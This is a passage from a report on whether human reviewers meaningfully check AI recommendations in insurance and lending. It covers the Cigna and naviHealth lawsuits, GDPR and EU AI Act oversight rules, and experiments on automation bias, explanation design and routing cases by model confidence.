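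In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied both that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that the company's decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits. In 2023, the company publicly described PxDx as simple sorting software that matches codes and does not use AI. If so, PxDx is not an AI tool, but the question of whether a doctor's approval amounts to a review is the same either way.

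The lawsuit has narrowed. The judge agreed with Cigna that three of the patients lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. This suggests that patients can find it hard to tell which process led to a denial. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August dropped another plaintiff, leaving two. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to let them represent 3 million people.

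### What the two cases can show about pressure

The naviHealth documents show that the company measured how closely its staff's cases matched a prediction, and the interviews show that some staff believed their jobs depended on a close match. Neither source shows how many decisions the target changed, because nobody recorded what the case managers would have done without it. The reporters interviewed a few former employees, one of whom had been fired, and current employees who were content with the system had less reason to talk to them.

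The personnel records that UnitedHealth must now hand over could help show whether the target affected coordinators' decisions. If coordinators who were over their target late in the year approved fewer extra days for similar patients than those comfortably under it, that would be good evidence that it did. Researchers found something similar at the Chinese lender, where officers who were behind on approvals made less profitable changes to the AI's recommendations.

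If the allegations are true, the two insurers had different problems. naviHealth's case managers knew their patients and often disagreed with the prediction, but they risked trouble if they acted on that disagreement. Removing the target might have been enough to change their decisions. Cigna's doctors never opened the files, so they had no basis for disagreeing, and removing a penalty would not have changed that.

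### When a score counts as the decision

American law already requires a reviewer to do more than sign a denial for a Medicare patient. In *Fox v. Bowen*, a 1987 case that the reporters Ross and Herman describe, a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. The agency that runs Medicare told the reporters that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay, but cannot end payment based on the prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first. The rule specifies what the clinician must examine, but it doesn't prevent an employer from rewarding her for matching the software's prediction.

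Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. In guidelines from 2018, European data protection authorities said that a token human review is not enough to avoid this rule. If a lender has a loan officer make the final decision, for example, the officer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

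The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, and she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores, while its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case said that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

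The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, borrowers would be left unprotected, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could say it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Even then, the law allows an automated score if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A reviewer at that stage has an advantage over a loan officer who sees the score first, because the applicant can point out what is wrong with the score. But this safeguard depends on people complaining, and the nH Predict figures suggest that very few patients do.

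The Court did not say how strongly a lender may draw on a score. Suppose a bank's tool recommends declining 1,000 people and its loan officers decline 970 of them. The officers may be following the score, or they may be reaching the same conclusion from the bank statements the model used. The bank could find out by showing its officers one of two equally accurate scores at random, as in the admissions experiment. If their decisions hardly changed with the score, the bank would have good evidence that they did not draw strongly on it.

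Similarly, under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This wording focuses on what the reviewer does but, like the Court's phrase, does not specify how a lender should measure it.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains a general duty of human oversight. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that the Act lists by use. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and must enable the people who do so to:

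- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as automatically relying or over-relying on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A case manager with 40 patients and a 1% target might have the competence and the formal authority, but she arguably lacks the support.

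The duty on automation bias is weaker than it may appear, because being aware of the bias does not always prevent it. The students in Skitka's flight experiment had been warned that the aid could be wrong, but still followed most of its wrong instructions. A lender could use a training video to make its underwriters aware of automation bias without changing any of their decisions.

The list of high-risk uses includes assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It leaves out much of underwriting, including car and home insurance and the furniture workshop's policy. The bakery's loan isn't covered if a company is the borrower, but it may be if the owner borrows in her own name.

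None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit scoring and to life and health insurance, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Until the credit-scoring duties start, the GDPR is a European lender's main legal reason to make its human review meaningful.

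### What insurance and financial supervisors expect

Supervisors' guidance covers many of the policies that the AI Act leaves out. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, adopted its *Model Bulletin* on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and more than twenty states have since issued a version of it. The bulletin, which covers underwriting, pricing and claims, calls for each insurer to have a written programme for governing its AI systems. It also states that existing laws on unfair practices apply to decisions made with AI. Regulators can ask for an insurer's records of testing, validation and auditing.

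The bulletin says that an insurer's controls should reflect the risk to consumers, and it lists the degree of human involvement in the final decision as one factor. Considering human involvement is reasonable if reviewers catch errors. But if an insurer relaxes its checks on a pricing model because an underwriter approves each price, and the underwriter accepts every price the model produces, neither the checks nor the underwriter's review protects the policyholder.

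The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority published its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* in August 2025. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. Under the opinion, insurers should maintain human oversight throughout a system's life, assign clear responsibilities and provide suitable training, all in proportion to the risk. The opinion applies to the furniture workshop's policy, which Article 14 does not cover.

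| | Workshop's policy (a company) | Bakery's loan (a company) | An individual's loan | An individual's life insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | From December 2027 | From December 2027 |
| US model bulletin | Yes, in states that adopted it | No | No | Yes, in states that adopted it |
| European insurance supervisor's opinion | Yes | No | No | Only for uses that are not high-risk |

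The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has relied on general duties instead of AI-specific rules. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of the business. In January 2026, the FCA began a review, led by executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that AI systems will go beyond assisting people and carry out decisions "within agreed parameters". A person who sets those parameters oversees thousands of decisions at once and may not see any individual file.

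*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, makes seven recommendations to the FCA's board. *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (Kirk, Toms and colleagues, 2026) explains that the review considers the current approach a credible basis for regulating AI, but concludes that the FCA can no longer supervise only one firm at a time, because many firms depend on the same AI systems. This shared dependence also matters for human review. If ten lenders use the same scoring model and their loan officers all tend to accept its advice, an applicant whom the model scores wrongly may get the same wrong answer from all ten.

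A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) says that the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime will stay as they are, and that the firm expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. The FCA also plans to publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. For now, a British lender must decide for itself what counts as adequate review of an AI recommendation. A senior manager who must answer for the results has a reason to find out whether her staff catch the tool's errors, but also a reason to settle for a well-documented procedure, because that is easier to defend than evidence that her staff missed errors.

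### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that staff be able to override it, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green objects to all of them because the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies require of them. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is on a particular case, and often override it when it is right.

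He concludes from this that if the reviewer does not catch the errors, the policy offers false reassurance and makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. The institution can answer criticism of the algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, it can blame that person, who may have had little time or information and no say in choosing the tool.

The disputes over naviHealth illustrate the argument. UnitedHealth's main answer to criticism of nH Predict is that physicians make every denial. This is a good answer if the physicians review each case properly, but if they mostly confirm what reaches them, their presence protects the company from criticism without protecting patients. A physician's signature on a denial does not help an outsider tell which is true. The case does not prove Green's wider claim, though, because nobody knows whether regulators would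 have restricted the tool if no physicians had been involved.

The lending records are also less discouraging than one would expect from Green's argument, because suppliers' staff and the Chinese lender's officers sometimes had information that the model lacked. Removing these employees because most human review is poor would lose that information.

Defenders of oversight duties can reply that the law could require oversight to work and demand evidence that it does. Green agrees with much of this. He proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence for the kind of human oversight it plans, before the public and its representatives approve the system. The disagreement is therefore mainly about duties that require a human reviewer but no proof that the reviewer makes a difference.

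Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A regulator could reasonably interpret this as requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, perhaps from audits with planted mistakes. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and a company could try to comply with an override button, a training course and a written procedure.

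Private insurers and lenders do not need public approval for their tools, so supervisors would have to ask for the evidence and decide what to do when the results are poor. Banning every tool whose reviewers failed the test could leave some lenders with worse decisions, since at the American car lender, software alone earned more per loan than human underwriters did. But a lender whose loan officers catch almost none of a tool's errors should not be able to count those officers as a safeguard. It would have to show that the tool's decisions are acceptable without their review.

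## Changing what the underwriter sees

A bank or insurer can try to reduce uncritical acceptance by changing the underwriter's screen. It can hide the recommendation until she has made up her own mind, show the tool's reasons, replace a score with a plain yes or no, or add a second opinion. Any of these changes might only make her more suspicious of everything the tool recommends. A change works if underwriters accept wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often.

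The second half of the test matters more as the tool gets better. If *e* is the share of yes-or-no recommendations that are wrong, then

change in accuracy = *e* × fall in over-reliance − (1 − *e*) × rise in under-reliance

When a tool is wrong on 10% of files, a one-point rise in under-reliance cancels out a nine-point fall in over-reliance. If the tool is wrong on 2%, the same rise cancels out a 49-point fall.

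### Loan evaluators who saw the tool's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with loan evaluators. Each evaluator decided alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than those the evaluators or the algorithm made alone.

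Tian Lu explained where the improvement came from in an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons made their overrides more selective but not much more frequent. They were more likely to disagree when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent, which the researchers call self-contradiction, and these disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

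Suppose a tool recommends declining the bakery's loan and lists a long trading history, low debts and steady deposits as its main factors. A loan officer who sees only "decline" has no particular reason to doubt it. If she also sees the factors, which would normally support approval, she has a reason to look at this file again and can still trust the tool on others.

According to Lu, the evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted. They therefore seem to have overruled more of the wrong recommendations to decline without overruling many more of the right ones, as the test requires. But they may still have approved some more borrowers who defaulted. If a default costs $40,000 and a good loan earns $4,000, as in the earlier example, one extra default cancels the profit on ten good loans that would otherwise have been declined.

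Simply telling staff to challenge the tool would probably have worked less well, because too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators also disagreed more when their way of deciding differed from the algorithm's, but those differences did not improve the results.

The reasons did not always help, either. Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, reports in its summary of the experiment that disclosing them made the collaboration more valuable when evaluators had rich information, but less valuable when they had little. Perhaps a reason is useful mainly to someone who has other facts to compare it with, and may only persuade someone who doesn't.

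In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), Lu and Yingjie Zhang found a similar pattern in a separate experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and visits to cinemas and hospitals. *Better together* (2025), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, reports that when evaluators had all of these facts but no AI, 10.6% of the loans they approved defaulted. The default rate was 5.2% for the AI's own choices and 3.1% for evaluators who had all the facts and the AI's recommendations and explanations.

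Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate, which matters because a lower default rate can come from approving fewer people. The gap between men and women shrank as well. The AI had treated spending on online games as an important sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men. When evaluators could see this, they reconsidered, and sometimes connected it with other facts that the AI had overlooked. People did not improve on the AI when they had only the explanations or only the extra facts.

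### Deciding before the advice appears

Every evaluator in *The Power of Disagreement* decided before seeing the recommendation, so the experiment cannot show whether that order helped. Psychologists call deciding first a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three forms in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment with 199 people who had to find healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some participants decided first and could then revise their answer, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked.

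These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who are probably not the people an employer worries about most. The participants were online volunteers. An underwriter who dislikes a screen has to use it all day, so she has more reason than they did to find a way around it. She can type "accept" as her first opinion on every file, answer an email while she waits for the advice, or ask for it every time.

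A hypothetical restaurant applying for property insurance can illustrate what the order of the screens changes. The form describes a sandwich shop with no deep frying, but the broker has attached a menu that lists fried chicken. The restaurant bought a fryer last year and did not update the form. The insurer's guidelines require a referral to a senior underwriter for any restaurant with a fryer, but the tool has relied on the form and recommends binding the policy at a low premium.

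On an advice-first screen, the underwriter sees "Bind, low cooking risk". If she checks, she will probably open the form, because the recommendation is based on it. The form lists no deep frying, so she accepts the recommendation and repeats the tool's mistake, even though she checked.

On a judgement-first screen, the underwriter gets the documents and records the cooking equipment and her own decision. If she reads the menu, she writes "possible fryer, refer". When the tool then recommends binding, she has a specific objection and can phone the broker. But if she reads only the form, she writes "bind" and the tool recommends the same. She may be more confident in this wrong answer than if she had simply accepted the tool's recommendation, because she thinks two separate judgements support it. A screen with the question "What does the menu show?" would prevent this, but someone has to know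 in advance that menus matter.

The order can also do harm when the tool is right. Suppose another restaurant serves fried chicken that a supplier cooks elsewhere, and the tool has found this in the supplier's contract. The underwriter sees fried chicken on the menu, writes "refer", and may keep that answer, as participants in the credit-rating experiments tended to do.

An invented example shows how an insurer could weigh these effects. The tool misses a hazard on 20 of 1,000 restaurant files. If underwriters see the tool's advice first, they catch 4 of those 20 and needlessly refer 10 of the other 980. If they make their own judgement first, they catch 10 but needlessly refer 20.

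| Effect of putting judgement first | Change | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards caught, worth $2,500 each in expected claims | 6 more | +$15,000 |
| Needless referrals, at $150 each | 10 more | −$1,500 |
| Underwriters' time, at 5 minutes a file and $60 an hour | 83 hours more | −$5,000 |
| Total | | +$8,500 |

The new screen adds ten errors and removes six, which lowers accuracy, but the insurer still gains. Most of the cost is time spent on files with no hazard, so the insurer could gain more by using the screen only on files where an error is likely, if it can identify them.

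A more drastic version is to hide the advice from the employee entirely. Lu's research page describes an unpublished field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology company. When buyers saw an AI's recommendations, they put in less effort and costs rose. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers worked harder, partly because they knew someone was monitoring them. An insurer could do the same by sending the tool's price only to the person who reviews the underwriter's quote. But the reviewer might then favor the tool's price over the underwriter's knowledge of the risk, a danger the researchers also point out.

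Changing only the wording is much cheaper. In another of Lu's field experiments, microlending evaluators saw a prompt saying that they were the main authority in the decision. They processed information more deeply and felt more responsible, without finding the work harder. The summary reports only that decisions did not get worse, so the prompt may have made people more thoughtful without helping them catch more errors.

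### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations are the most popular remedy for distrust, but they can easily make people rely on a tool when it is wrong. In experiments published in 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made online workers more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is unsurprising if the explanation gives only reasons in favor of the recommendation. A tool can list reasons for binding the restaurant's policy, such as the restaurant's small size and lack of past claims, and all of them can be true even if the decision is wrong.

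Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in five studies, in which 731 online participants had to find the way out of a maze with help from an AI that sometimes chose the wrong exit. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. They made little difference if the maze was easy anyway or the explanation was as hard to follow as the maze. In the earlier inequality, a useful explanation lowers *k*, the effort a check takes.

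For the restaurant, the explanation "low cooking risk, typical of this kind of business" gives the underwriter nothing to check. "No deep frying: application form, question 14", with a link to the page, takes seconds to verify. That would help her catch the tool misreading the form, but here the form itself is wrong. Easy checking could even do harm, because a quick look at question 14 may convince her that she has done her job. A link to the menu would be more useful, but a tool that had taken the menu into account would probably not have made the mistake.

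An explanation can also draw attention to the wrong fact. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors at a public employment service a model that predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment. Some counsellors also saw which facts had influenced the prediction. Their decisions were worse when the explanation gave a fact an importance that conflicted with what they already believed. Wan and colleagues argue that people concentrate on the conflict and neglect other relevant facts. An underwriter who disagrees with the weight a tool gives a restaurant's postcode might spend her time on that and overlook the menu.

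### Explanations and different kinds of error

The UK's financial regulator tested which kind of explanation helps people notice a bad credit decision. For *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants were consumers, and the researchers asked them to imagine being the applicant. Each participant saw five credit decisions and earned money for correctly accepting or challenging them.

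Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrong rejections, each with a different cause:

- The algorithm used false data. It counted a debt collection account that, according to the applicant's profile, did not exist.
- The algorithm relied too much on one fact. It rejected someone because of past debt collection and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
- The algorithm left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

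Participants could check the false data directly, but for the other two errors they had to judge whether the algorithm's reasoning was sensible. The answers for those two cases are more debatable, because a decision counted as "wrong" when it did not match the researchers' own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment.

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with sources and the average for past applicants, but did not explain how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the facts the algorithm had used and how much each one mattered. The third listed the same facts and how much they mattered, along with their sources and the averages for past applicants. The fourth added the exact rule to the third, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The table shows the percentage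 of participants who judged each decision correctly.

| Decision | All available data | Facts used and their importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right acceptance | 96 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Right rejection | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong: false data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Wrong: too much weight on one fact | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Wrong: relevant facts left out | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

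Which explanation worked best depended on the error. Explanations limited to the facts the algorithm had used helped slightly with the false data, perhaps because participants had fewer entries to read. For the other errors, the list of all available data was clearly better. On average, participants who saw the list accepted 27% of the wrong decisions, while those who saw the rule accepted 39%. Since the explanations made no significant difference to how people judged the right decisions, the list passes the test compared with the other three. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment does not show whether the list was better than no explanation.

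Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether the rule was good. Their experiment was not designed to test this, but such behaviour would explain why adding the rule to the combined explanation cut detection of the one-fact error by 12 percentage points. Participants did not notice that the extra detail was misleading them. Of those who saw the list, 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups. An insurer that asked underwriters which explanation they preferred might well choose a worse one.

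The microloan evaluators, by contrast, did better when they could see the AI's reasoning, and they questioned the weight it gave to online games. They evaluated loans for a living, so they had their own ideas about what predicts repayment. They also had dozens of facts to set against the AI's reasons. Either difference from the consumers could explain the result. The comparison suggests that showing reasons is safer when people can judge them, but nobody has tested consumers and professionals on the same screen.

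In insurance underwriting, a misread floor area resembles the false-data error, and the restaurant's menu is closer to a relevant fact left out. A screen that links each figure to its source would help underwriters notice the misread floor area. It should also list the documents the tool did not use, so that underwriters can notice an omission like the menu.

### Showing a score or only a yes or no

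In an experiment with lending professionals, a risk score was less useful than a bare "approve" or "decline", even though a score also shows how close a case is. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to decide on simplified versions of real loan applications, and paid them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some participants had no AI, some saw the AI's estimate as a percentage, and others saw only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

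The specialists who saw only whether a loan fell above or below the 50% line were the most accurate. They were 6 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 4 points more accurate and about 7% faster than those who saw the percentage. The lines at 30% and 70% did not work as well, so simplicity alone does not explain the improvement.

Dreyfuss and Hoong explain it by showing where using the score badly changes a person's decision. Suppose the AI gives a loan a 60% chance of repayment. The correct decision is to approve, but an officer who dislikes the file and gives the score too little weight may still decline. If the screen shows only "above 50%", she has to treat the loan like a typical one above the line, which might have a 75% chance of repayment, and that may be enough for her to approve. The line works best at the point where someone with only the AI's score would switch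 from declining to approving.

In the experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked, so the best they could do was to follow it every time, even though that meant accepting all of its wrong recommendations. The simpler screen made their decisions more accurate, but it may have done so by making them more willing to follow the advice rather than better at spotting errors.

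A loan officer with soft information, such as why the bakery's deposits collapsed in March, needs to know whether the tool's "decline" was a close call that this information should reverse or a strong warning that it should not. A yes-or-no screen hides the difference. But the radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied did worse when the AI gave a mid-range probability, so people may not use a close call well. The lender could show the plain answer by default and reveal the score to officers who record new information about the borrower, but this combination is untested.

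The gains also varied widely between people. Men gained nearly four times as much accuracy from the AI as women, although the two groups were about equally accurate without it. Specialists with less industry experience also gained more. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing the line separately for each person, using their past decisions, would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. That figure is a prediction from their model, and to do this a lender would need many past decisions with known outcomes for each employee.

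Over half of the specialists preferred either a yes-or-no signal or no AI to the full score, and those who chose the signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus to have it. Unlike cognitive forcing, showing less information is a change that staff might ask for.

Displaying the tool's stated confidence is another way to show uncertainty, but it helps only if the tool is more confident when it is right. In the 2026 trivia tournament, stated confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right. If the tool is 95% confident that the restaurant has no fryer because the form wrongly says so, displaying that figure will make the underwriter's decision worse. Before adding confidence figures to the screen, an insurer can check whether the tool was right more often on past files where it was more confident.

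### Second opinions

A second adviser might draw attention to something the first one missed, but a disagreement between them doesn't show which one is wrong. In a 2024 study, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin gave people an AI's recommendation together with a second opinion from another person or another AI. Participants followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often. When participants could choose when to ask for another person's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without this side effect.

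A language model can provide a second opinion on every file at little cost. In *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), participants recruited on Prolific predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. An AI gave them recommendations, which were right 76% of the time on incomes and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 then explained how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation. Some participants read these explanations one at a time, others saw them all at once, and a third group saw none. Neither format made decisions significantly more accurate than showing no explanations.

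GPT-4 was a poor source of independent advice here. It had no information about how the AI had reached its recommendation, and it was instructed to justify that recommendation whether or not it was right. Its explanations therefore did little to help readers tell good recommendations from bad ones.

In a follow-up experiment, an algorithm selected which of GPT-4's explanations to show. It had learned from earlier participants how each kind of explanation changed people's decisions, and it showed those most likely to lead to a correct decision. Participants in this group saw fewer explanations, relied less on wrong recommendations and made more accurate decisions than those who saw explanations selected in other ways.

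An insurer could not easily copy this method, because the algorithm needs a record of how underwriters react to each explanation on files with known answers, and few insurers have one. The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the tool is wrong. When the AI is wrong on 38% of cases, as it was for reoffending, a ten-point fall in over-reliance improves accuracy unless under-reliance rises by more than about six points. With a tool that is wrong on 10% of files, a rise of just over one point is enough to cancel the benefit.

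A second language model that reads the restaurant's application form will probably agree with the first. The underwriter would then see two tools and the form agree, although all three depend on the owner's outdated answer. Agreement of this kind also misled the trivia experts. A second opinion would be more useful if it were based on different evidence. For example, the second model could see the menu, the accounts and the photographs but not the form. If it then reported a possible fryer, the underwriter would know that the sources conflict and where to look.

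### Professionals and online volunteers

The experiments on disclosed reasons and yes-or-no signals used people who work in lending. The experiments on cognitive forcing, mazes, second opinions and the regulator's four explanations used online participants, who had no professional judgement to apply and would never see the cases again. None of these experiments tested insurance underwriters.

The volunteers also saw far more errors than an underwriter should. Three of the five decisions in the regulator's experiment were wrong. If a screen rarely reveals a mistake, underwriters could be clicking through it out of habit within a month, even if it keeps volunteers alert for half an hour.

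A screen that encourages scepticism also looks better when the tool is often wrong. Suppose a new screen lowers over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raises under-reliance by 2. If the tool is wrong on 60% of cases, as in the regulator's experiment, accuracy rises by 6.4 points. If it is wrong on 10%, accuracy falls by 0.6 points. An insurer that tests the screen on difficult files, where the tool makes many mistakes, could therefore approve a change that makes its ordinary decisions worse.

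## Changing which files are reviewed and how reviewers are checked

A lender can also change which files its underwriters see without changing what the screen shows. Under referral by confidence, the tool decides the cases it scores as clear and sends the rest to underwriters. If the underwriters do not see the tool's recommendation on those files, they cannot accept it uncritically. But nobody reviews the clear cases, so the tool's decisions on them have to be reliable.

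### Letting the tool decide the clear cases

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, set out a way to choose which cases people should get. (The first two also worked on the radiology experiment.) Their task was to classify statements as true or false. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If its scores are calibrated, the AI working alone is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be how often people are right when they see that estimate. The AI should decide whenever

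*V*(*x*) < the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

The researchers measured *V*(*x*) online with 1,501 American adults, who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned after each answer whether the statement was true. GPT-4o, which had no web access, supplied the estimates.

Participants were right on 73.5% of statements and would have been right on 73.3% if they had copied the AI, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was near 50%.

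A second group of participants then tried several arrangements.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's estimate? | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The AI on confident cases, people on the rest | Yes | 74.9% |
| The AI on confident cases, people on the rest | No | 74.7% |
| People on every case | Yes | 72.3% |
| People on every case | No | 68.9% |
| The AI on every case | | 73.3% |

The best arrangement showed people the AI's estimate on the cases referred to them, but hiding it made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 45 seconds on each statement when they judged them all with the AI's help. Referring only some statements to people cut the average to 20 seconds with the estimate shown and 16 with it hidden, counting automated statements as zero.

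Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's underuse of the AI to overconfidence. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but put too much on their own information, whereas the radiologists had seemed to underweight the AI. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, which depends on a model of how people form beliefs. If this analysis is right, assuring staff that a tool is accurate would not solve the problem.

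The researchers also calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. People would still receive some of the statements, but far fewer, and the best arrangement would barely beat the AI alone. A loan officer may add more than these participants did, because she can phone the bakery and ask about its deposits.

Deciding which cases to automate requires knowing how accurate people are on those cases, as well as how confident the AI is. Suppose a tool is right on 96% of the loans it calls clear. Automating those loans improves accuracy if loan officers are right on 93% of them, but reduces it if they are right on 99%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) shows a more general limit on fixed rules that turn calibrated probabilities from several people or machines into a yes-or-no decision. No such rule can guarantee results at least as good as the weakest member's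 unless it effectively always follows the same member. One possible exception is to let a member step in only when the answer is obvious, but high confidence does not meet that standard. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so a bank that has measured how its own staff and tool perform can still find a combination that works.

Banks also need to define "clear" differently, because their two kinds of error have different costs. In the earlier example, a default costs $40,000 and turning away a good borrower costs $4,000, so the bank breaks even at a default risk of 9.1%. A loan with a 50% risk is an easy decline, even though nobody knows whether that borrower would repay. Approving a loan with a 9% risk would earn the bank only $40 on average, so that decision is close. The loan officer should review the 9% loan, because one phone call could change the decision.

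### When the tool is confidently wrong

Referring files by the tool's confidence works only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on questions about mortgage applications, such as which deposits count as large. They adapted 47 questions that users had put to a working loan chatbot and wrote four test cases for each. The bank statements were invented but followed patterns in 300 real ones. Four of the nine authors work at the mortgage technology company Tidalwave.

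Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 80.8%. F1 falls when an answer includes wrong items or leaves out right ones. Gemini usually erred by listing transactions that did not belong. The researchers had each model rate its confidence in every transaction it listed from 1 to 5, and deleted those rated below 5. Gemini's score rose to 83.6%, and five other models also improved, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's score fell from 80.7% to 77.8%. The researchers chose the cutoff by trying several on Gemini, so its improvement may be smaller on new questions.

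Toles and colleagues suggest sending doubtful transactions to an underwriter, but they tested only deleting them. Referral would rely on the same ratings. Even after the deletions, roughly 30 of Gemini's 108 answers to questions that asked for a list of transactions included at least one wrong transaction, and Gemini had given all of those the top rating. A lender that referred only lower-rated transactions would not send these to its underwriters.

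Asking the model again would not reliably expose these errors either. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get a question wrong on one set of documents after getting it wrong on another set as after getting it right. Most of its errors came from consistent false assumptions, such as that every wire transfer is international. To find these errors, the lender needs to check some of the answers the model gives with high confidence.

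The models also treated deposits differently depending on the sender's name. When the researchers asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the models picked 15.7% of those from senders with English names and 74.0% of those from senders with non-English names. If a lender referred every application with a possible foreign deposit, applicants whose relatives have Arabic or Chinese names would wait for a manual review more often.

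### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

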